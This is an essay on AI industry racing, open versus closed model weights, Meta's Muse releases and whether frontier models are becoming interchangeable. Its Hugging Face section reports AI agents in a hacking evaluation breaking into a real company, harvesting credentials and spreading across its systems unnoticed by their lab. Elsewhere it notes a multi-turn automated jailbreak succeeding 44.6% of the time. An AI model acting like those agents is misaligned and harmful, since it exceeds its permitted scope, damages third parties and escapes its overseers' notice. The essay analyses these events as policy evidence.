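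For catastrophic risks, the number of firms may matter more than what their customers want. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

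Extra speed does proportionally more for a firm when it has more competitors. Suppose that a firm's chance of finishing first equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms goes 1% faster, its chance rises from 50% to about 50.25%, a relative gain of 0.5%. If one of five equal firms does so, its chance rises from 20% to about 20.16%, a relative gain of 0.8%. Extra safety doesn't become more valuable to the firm in the same way, so the balance shifts toward speed.

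The paper also identifies a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, so much of the pool goes to speed that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

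Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $150 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 50%, building AGI is worth −$25 billion on average. Letting a rival build it is worth −$75 billion, because the firm faces the same risk of catastrophe and gets nothing if all goes well. The firm would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

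The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, since the firms can do more safety work too. Above the critical size, it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, a cautious public project, or a believable promise by one firm to go slower can help in some circumstances. The promise helps because rivals slow down in response. They suggest that companies may ask for regulation for the same reason, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each firm to keep up.

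The firms in the model believe that being first to AGI is enormously valuable, so the model can't show that firms would race without that prize. It is evidence only about fragmentation, which is still relevant because commoditization may bring in more firms, and more rivals also meant less restraint in Gan's model.

One part of the reasoning still applies to firms that don't expect a great prize. A firm whose absence would hardly change the chance of a catastrophe protects almost nobody by staying out, so ordinary profits are reason enough for it to continue. In the example above, the firm would still rather build AGI than leave it to a rival even if AGI's value to its builder fell from $100 billion to $1 billion.

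### What people do in a laboratory race

These models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online and analyzed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned the following points per round, with each point worth two pence:

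| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe development therefore earned players 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or £2, and tied players shared the prize. But winners risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

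The results didn't support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates of unsafe choices were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe choices either. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the rate of unsafe choices was 64.0%, about a third of a standard deviation higher than in the other two groups.

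The findings about rivalry came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest pattern was imitation. If a rival had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of making one were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. But some pairs were more reckless than others throughout the game, which could produce part of this link without imitation. In an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

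The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less certain and too strong for these data. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by roughly a quarter to a third, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again.

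The game also had a prize of 100 points for winning, while always choosing unsafe development over the expected nine rounds earned about 13 points more than always choosing safe development. Players who hurried may therefore have been chasing the prize rather than protecting their current income. A better test of the second view would drop the prize, make players who fell behind lose income in every round, and put some of the harm on bystanders. In this experiment, only the winners could suffer a setback from their own unsafe choices, which gave them more reason to be careful than a firm has when its mistakes hurt other people.

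*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) later examined larger races, of three to five competitors, with AI models as the players. It found no single effect of adding competitors, because different models reacted differently. This does little to test the fragmentation argument, since models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race, which makes their choices poor evidence about how companies would behave.

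### When rivals can agree to go slower

Firms that copy a rival's haste may also copy its restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no final prize, two firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race. Each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, and races forever once the other speeds up. This threat can work when the shared danger is great enough that both firms do better going slowly than racing.

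The threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and a new model stays secret for six months before release. A firm that breaks away then gains the equivalent of three months' work at full speed before its rival finds out. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can hold to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high enough, they can hold to it however long the delay is, and when the danger is low enough, they can't hold to it even if the delay is very short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the labs, such as staff from the testing organization METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

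Such an arrangement would be easier to apply to speed than to cost. Competitors see a new model on the day of its release, but they may never learn that a firm has cut back its monitoring or removed a filter to save money. Two firms could therefore trust each other to delay a launch but still reasonably suspect each other of cutting safeguards.

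## The view that spreading models widely is itself the safeguard

How carefully each firm behaves may matter less if the greatest danger is one company or government holding AI that nobody else can match. On this view, it is good that followers copy leaders and that models get cheap, because nobody can dominate when everyone has similar AI. The best-known advocate is Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than "about any of the specific risks".

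Meta also has a commercial reason to want cheap models, and it is older than the safety argument.

### Why an advertising company might give models away

In a 2002 essay, *Strategy Letter V*, the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky advised companies to turn their complements, the products people use alongside theirs, into commodities. His example was Microsoft, which let many manufacturers build PCs that ran its operating system. Competition made the PCs cheap, so Microsoft sold more copies of the operating system.

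Cheap AI models could also raise ad sales for a platform such as Meta. Suppose a platform earns $200 billion a year from ads and $1 billion from selling access to its models. If releasing the weights halves its model sales, it loses $500 million. If cheaper AI raises its ad sales by 0.5%, it gains $1 billion. A lab that earned $20 billion a year from model access and nothing from ads would lose $10 billion if releasing its weights also halved its model sales.

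In 2024, Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, "doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for closed providers (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

The argument better explains why Meta would want models to be cheap than why it would pay to make them cheap. As an advertising company, Meta gains just as much when DeepSeek releases a good model. Giving away its own model brings further benefits only if outside developers build their tools around it, or if Meta would otherwise depend on a competitor for its models. Both reasons were stronger in 2023, when there were few good open models.

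### From Llama to Muse

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 and released several more versions over the next two years. Then its strategy changed. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data included the answers to benchmark tests, and Meta reorganized its AI labs. *Life After Llama* recounts that in June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data company, and made Scale's cofounder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It named the new group Meta Superintelligence Labs, after the term for AI far more capable than people.

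Meta announced the group's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, in *Introducing Muse Spark: Scaling Towards Personal Superintelligence*, but did not release the weights. People could use the model free in Meta's apps, and selected partners got access through an API. But an Axios report from the launch, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*, mentioned plans for an open-source version.

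Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a group of models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Axios reported that they would follow in the "coming weeks".

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 2 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, a better model than version 1.2, without deciding whether to publish its weights. On October 15, Meta released the weights it had promised under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two high-end desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open,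 The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a license with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use the model free, which implies that some can't.

The same week, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, its most capable models so far. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, developers could use Muse Wonder through the company's API and its coding product, Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full.

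### How firmly Meta expected interchangeable models

Meta released the weights as promised, but by then the model it had called its best in August was two releases old. A company that expected all models to be interchangeable would have had little reason to wait, or to pay one researcher hundreds of millions of dollars. It could have used someone else's open model in its apps.

More charitably, Meta may have wanted good models for its own products without depending on a rival, and expected those models to justify what it paid the best researchers. Its openness was also always conditional. In 2024 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that a large change in capabilities might make it unsafe to open a model, and in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released. The closed launch of April 2026 was consistent with both statements.

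Still, Meta's commercial position explains the timing at least as well as its caution does. If safety had been the main reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, it would be odd to open a later and presumably more capable version six months afterward. The change was that Meta now had newer models to sell. Its 2024 reasoning also applies less well to a company with a paid API and a subscription coding product, because giving away the newest model would now undercut revenue that Meta is trying to build, even if that revenue is perhaps a small share of its total.

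In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on August 10, Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy innovations within months. He adds that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced at a given cost. That is close to the outlook of Staple, the hypothetical firm that expects rivals to catch up but still has reason to hurry. Zuckerberg also takes seriously the possibility that one self-improving system could overtake everyone, which would amount to a decisive prize. Meta seems to have expected models to converge in most respects while spending heavily in case they didn't.

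### The argument from the balance of power

Zuckerberg's safety argument starts from the claim that people want incompatible things, so no single AI could serve all of them, however well its developers trained it. Whoever controlled a lone superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. He concludes that trying to perfect one benevolent system is a mistake, and that safety has to come from people and institutions checking one another, as they do in a democracy.

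Zuckerberg illustrates this with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, a single owner of superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everybody had those skills, they would use them to secure their own systems.

Criminals would have the models too, but supporters of this view expect the police, the military and other defenders to have more computing power than attackers, and so to get more out of the same models. They also argue that widely used open-source software has proved more secure than closed software, because more people look for its flaws and fix them.

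Many companies made similar claims in a July 2026 open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The signatories, including Meta and OpenAI, wrote that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They called dependence on a few closed models a risk in itself, since each is a single point of failure. They argued that open models let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards.

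The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and a lab's promise to use such power well is a poor substitute for other people being able to resist it. But a company can spread AI either by letting billions of people use a model on its own servers or by releasing the weights. Hosted access lets the company watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users, but the company can also cut off anyone else. People who hold the weights don't depend on the company, and that includes criminals. Releasing the weights therefore limits Meta's power the most, but it also leaves Meta least able to prevent harm.

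Equal access would not mean equal power either. Zuckerberg plans to offer free versions to everyone and auction extra computing. In the courtroom example, a large company could buy its lawyer a thousand times as much thinking time as a tenant could. Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, adds in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. Austin also doubts that people should trust a free personal assistant if advertisers can pay to influence its recommendations.

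### Whether more computing favors defenders

Defenders as a group will probably have more computing power than attackers, but that doesn't mean each defender will. A hospital with two IT staff gets little protection from a data center in another state unless someone uses it to check the hospital's systems.

Attack and defense may also scale differently, because an attacker may need only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Suppose a company's systems contain 20 serious flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and the company's AI has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that at least one flaw survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Raising the success rate to 99% still leaves an 18% chance, and at 99.9% it falls to 2%.

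This simple calculation assumes that the attacker finds whatever the defender missed, and that one flaw is enough. Real intrusions often need several flaws in a row, so blocking any step can stop them. Defenders can also see their own code, and a software maker can fix a flaw once for every customer who installs the update. The calculation does support one part of Zuckerberg's case. He expects AI eventually to make most code verifiably secure, and very thorough defense would change the odds. The danger is greatest before then, when AI is good enough to find many flaws but people haven't yet fixed them.

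Zuckerberg proposes that during that period, labs give the government copies of new models that are still in training, and lend it engineers, so that it can repair critical systems early. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with the claim that broad access is what protects people. A head start is useful because giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day could favor the attackers. Zuckerberg also writes that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models, which means somebody must be withholding those models from everyone else.

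If repairs run late, a company that hosts its model can postpone or withdraw a risky feature, but it cannot do either after releasing the model openly.

### Many eyes on a model's weights

The comparison with open-source software covers two claims. The first is that open models help people secure other software, which is plausible when the models are good at finding flaws. The second is that openness makes the models themselves safer, which the comparison supports less well.

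Nobody can read the 816 billion numbers in Muse Spark Open the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct a faulty line. Researchers can test the model, examine its internal workings and retrain it, and they can do much more of this with the weights than through an API. But when they discover that it gives dangerous help, they can't fix the copies that other people have already downloaded. The owner of a vulnerable software system usually wants the repair, but someone who wants dangerous help from a model will keep the old version even if others switch to a safer one.

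Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same reason in July 2025 for delaying an open model that the company had planned to release the following week. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) reproduces. The signatories of the July 2026 letter also acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that prohibition would be the wrong response.

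### Biological weapons and the option to adjust

The many-eyes argument is weakest for biology. A company can repair software and send the fix to millions of machines within days. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and people can die in the meantime. Even with vastly more computing power than an attacker, defenders could still have to wait for clinical trials.

Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He would control the physical materials, which he thinks is easier than controlling knowledge, and speed up the approval of treatments. He also says developers should adjust their strategy if harmful cases begin to appear.

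Controls on materials make sense whatever one thinks of open weights. The historical record is less reassuring, because it comes from a time when would-be attackers needed years of training or expert help, and AI may remove that need. The promise to adjust is the least convincing, because a developer could not change the model that had already helped cause the harm, only its next one.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, concludes from the company's tests that the first Muse Spark, without safeguards, met Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological misuse. Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute materially to the disasters the company was trying to prevent. It released the model after adding training to refuse dangerous requests, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users' behavior.

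When someone downloads a model's weights, the only safeguard that comes with them is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Meta can't monitor a copy running on someone's own computer, and a skilled user can train the refusals away. Even in an unmodified model, they don't always hold. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns of conversation got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 44.6% of the time. A company hosting the model can notice repeated attempts like these and close the account.

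Muse Spark Open is a later version with additional safety training. Meta reported that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework, although it released the weights before the full evaluation report. The extra training may make casual misuse harder, but it doesn't replace the two protections that depend on Meta running the model.

The same April report contains a better defense of the release, though Zuckerberg doesn't use it. If a bad actor could already download a model about as useful, releasing another added little danger. The researchers tested how well models could help with bottlenecks in developing chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on the biological test, and one of the open models they compared it with scored 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on the test of carrying out an operation. Muse Spark did better only on the chemical test, with 66.7 against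 53.3.

This reasoning is sound for a single release but troubling as a general rule. Each developer can justify releasing a slightly more dangerous model by pointing to the last open one, until the available models are far more dangerous than anything a developer would have released in one step. The rule also lets the least cautious developer set the standard for all the others.

### The Hugging Face incident

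In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and people on both sides of the debate have cited the case since. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious dataset to run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

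Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading models that other companies host. They had to submit thousands of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any of the credentials outside the company.

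Supporters of open models quickly cited the incident. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to supply them. The developer Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Zuckerberg mentioned it in his August essay as an example of a company using open models to patch vulnerabilities. This slightly overstates the model's role, because the disclosure describes GLM-5.2 analyzing logs and doesn't attribute any of the repairs to it.

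At first nobody knew where the attack had come from. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and the next day the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this sequence and adds that OpenAI later acknowledged missing early signals. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities.

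This strengthens part of the case for openness. The harm came from a closed lab that was slow to notice what its models were doing, and the victim defended itself with an open model. The incident gave the signatories of the July letter, published three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, a strong example of a closed system failing.

But the incident also shows that a capable model can attack a real company without anyone telling it to. OpenAI said its models had found and exploited a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked whether this put them at the "critical" level, at which OpenAI's policy requires it to halt development until it has suitable safeguards. If the weights of such a model were public, anyone could run it, and no single company could trace the activity to its own servers and shut it down.

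A narrower remedy for the lockout than open weights would be for providers to give vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions, although this would have to be in place before an attack and wouldn't keep sensitive data in-house. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job without being the best model, so the case supports having capable open models more than it supports opening every new one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

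David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew the opposite lesson. He posted that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, because the limits only made American companies less competitive. The spread of models can itself put pressure on safeguards, because customers who can download a model that doesn't refuse begin to see a rival's refusals as a defect.

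### Keeping the balance means keeping up

The hardest case for the balance of power is an AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg accepts that any lab that doesn't devote substantial computing to self-improvement will fall behind. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. With 1% of the world's computing, it would slightly outmatch the other 99%.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. But most of the hardware may not provide most of the intelligence. Suppose a lab assigns 80% of its computing to people and 20% to a self-improving system, which then becomes 100 times as efficient. The system's 20% can now do 25 times as much as the people's 80%. The remedy works only if the improvement quickly reaches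 the other 80%, and the system that found it might not share it.

He also hopes several labs will reach this stage at about the same time and keep one another in check, ideally with models that hold different values. Cheap copying may work against that, because models distilled from one another could share blind spots. Ten of them might then fail together where ten independently trained models wouldn't. Zuckerberg defends distillation in the same essay as a way for American open models to catch up.

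Zuckerberg also treats popularity as a safeguard. He reasons that billions of people won't adopt personal agents they don't trust, so if billions do adopt them, developers will have solved the problem of aligning AI with individuals' interests. But people often trust products that flatter them, and users who notice when an agent books the wrong flight can't easily tell how it would behave with far more power. Austin raises a separate difficulty. Some users want help with harassment or oppression, and an agent that fully shared their goals would provide it.

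The balance Zuckerberg hopes for wouldn't slow anyone down, even if it worked. A lab that fell behind could no longer check the leader, so each lab has both a duty and a commercial reason to keep pace. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead, though he allows that a longer lead might leave time for safer solutions. The models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that adding rivals of similar strength generally makes firms less willing to hold back. Zuckerberg writes that labs should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving system showed signs of harmful behavior, but by his own reasoning, a lab that stopped without the others would soon be too weak to balance them.

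## Are leading AI models becoming interchangeable?

Each of the three views rests on an assumption about how alike AI models already are. Full commoditization would mean that rival models do the same work about equally well, that customers can easily switch between them, and that competition has pushed prices close to the cost of running them. A market can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. Brands of bottled water, for example, taste much the same and shoppers can switch freely, yet the water sells for many times what it costs to produce.

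### How close the leaders are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In scores from October and November 2026, three companies were close together at the top, far ahead of the rest.

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
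| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | Moonshot | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |

Only five points separate the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta's Muse Wonder is 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2, despite Zuckerberg's claim that rivals copy innovations within months, though the stronger Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests in October. Positions near the top also shift. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, on a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, Google was closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February.

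Two models with similar averages can still differ in ways that matter to a particular customer. In October, six models from five companies each led at least one of the nine tests. Models also differ in their "hallucination rate", or tendency to guess when they don't know an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Muse Ember's is 17%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), mostly because it declines to answer so many questions. A hospital might care more about this rate than about a few points on the index.

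The differences between leading models may hardly matter for everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for long, complex or difficult tasks.

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* also considers price. It counts the developers on the price-quality frontier, meaning those with a model that no rival beats at the same price or less. The number rose from two to eight in three years. This is evidence of competition, but the eight firms' models needn't be close substitutes, because one may be the best, another the cheapest, and the rest somewhere in between. The count also depends on how price is measured. The OECD uses the price per token, but when Artificial Analysis compared models in November 2026 by the cost of completing a task, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had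 models on the frontier.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models are a good test of how quickly followers catch up, because once a capability is available in one, any company with enough chips can sell it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the date when a publicly sold closed model first matched an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

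The gap hasn't narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. After each release, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, which is how Kimi's 64 days became 93.

Extrapolating from a single index can be misleading. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) drew a line in June 2026 through the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, and it reached zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days. Dborin had warned readers not to trust the line, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

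Harder tests make open models look further behind. In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and best open model rose from 3 points to 12, and Fable 5.2 has since widened it to about 19. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on one of the coding tests, but it scored 34% on scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

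Followers may have tuned their models to public tests, or used distillation to imitate the leaders' answers without gaining the same general ability. Old tests can also hide a real gap, because no model can lead by much once all models score near the top. The 3-point gap therefore probably understated the leaders' advantage on difficult work.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the leaders' models can do. Mozilla, a nonprofit that favors open models, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the best closed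 model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about 7 hours. A buyer with 3-hour tasks could use either, but a buyer with 10-hour tasks has a reason to pay more for the closed model.

If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, cites a METR estimate that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled about every four months for models released since 2023. At that rate, a model 4.4 months ahead would be able to complete tasks 2.1 times as long as those the trailing model can.

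*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues that the gap between open models and the frontier moves in cycles. A frontier lab discovers a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models caught up in half the time in each new era. This is the best evidence that copying is getting faster, but three eras are very few data points, and the result depends on where each era starts and which tests represent it.

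The lag is also longer in cybersecurity, an area that matters for safety. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index matched closed models from six or seven months earlier.

### Whether customers can leave

There is much less evidence on how easily customers can switch between models. Narayanan and Kapur infer from the existence of routing software that switching is easy, but they don't measure how often customers use the software. The OECD notes that even data on market shares is hard to get.

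Usage of open models gives some indirect support to the idea that AI models are becoming interchangeable. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice as many as OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026. Fireworks' customers evidently don't depend on a leading lab for everything. But many of them may be using open models for simple jobs while still paying OpenAI or Anthropic for hard ones, which would make the models more like complements than substitutes.

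Switching may also become harder as companies give AI agents more access. A company can easily replace a chatbot that drafts marketing copy, but replacing an agent that can read the company's email and change its code requires new security checks and permissions. The OECD expects such concerns to raise switching costs and favor large firms that can bundle AI with security products.

### What prices show

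The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

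Broader price indices have fallen much more slowly than the 13-fold drop, which is a fall of 92%. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a quality-adjusted index from about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers. That index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51% a year.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the studies measure. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at each moment, while the indices cover a wide range of models, many of them poor value. Customers who always switched to the best bargain would have seen something like Epoch AI's rate. Zhu finds that prices for unchanged models fell by only about 10% a year, so customers who stayed with the same model would have saved very little. Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling,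 because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens.

None of these figures shows that price is close to cost. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) points out that frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and so considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks.

A rough comparison of revenue with computing costs suggests that Anthropic charges well above what it costs to serve customers. Cloutier and colleagues put the company's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, it would have come to only about 62 cents per dollar of revenue. The true cost of serving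 customers was lower, because some of the spending went to research and training.

That is far from Bertrand's outcome, in which a lab recovers only the cost of running its models. But Anthropic's revenue includes products such as Claude Code, its coding assistant, as well as plain model access, and a chip shortage could be keeping everyone's prices high. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, though demand for chips still exceeds supply. If supply catches up and margins stay high, scarcity will be a much weaker explanation for those margins.

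### Cheap old models and expensive new ones

The newest models sell at a premium. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens after a 20% price cut, against medians of $2 and $10 for comparable models. The model also uses nearly four times as many output tokens as the median model, which brings its average cost per index task to $26.54, about 190 times Muse Ember's 14 cents.

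OpenAI also raised its price when it had something new to sell. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra launched in September at 2.5 times its predecessor's price per token. Astra matched its predecessor on the general index, but did slightly better on coding and needed far fewer tokens. The premium soon became hard to justify. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that, less than four weeks later, OpenAI's own GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra at under a quarter of the cost per task.

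Old AI capabilities can become nearly fully commoditized while the newest ones still earn a premium. Watkins compares this to the car market, where last year's model is much cheaper than this year's. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021, and three years later a model of similar quality cost six cents. But OpenAI's first frontier reasoning model again launched at $60.

The speed of the price decline is consistent with leading models becoming interchangeable. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given performance level falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. At the initial rate, a task that costs $10 at launch costs $3.40 after three months and $1.16 after six, so a lab can keep charging $10 only by offering something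 new.

Leading therefore brings a company a series of small, short-lived commercial rewards rather than one decisive prize. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws a similar conclusion from how quickly good models reach home computers. A fixed level of capability is unlikely to protect a company's market position, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer better services around them.

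### The squeeze and the escape from it

Narayanan and Kapur consider the present a poor guide to the industry's future. Labs can charge a premium now because each expensive round of training still produces a noticeably better model. Narayanan and Kapur expect that when those gains slow, competition will push the price of using a model toward its marginal cost. Their argument is compatible with Anthropic's current margins, but it depends on a slowdown that may not come soon.

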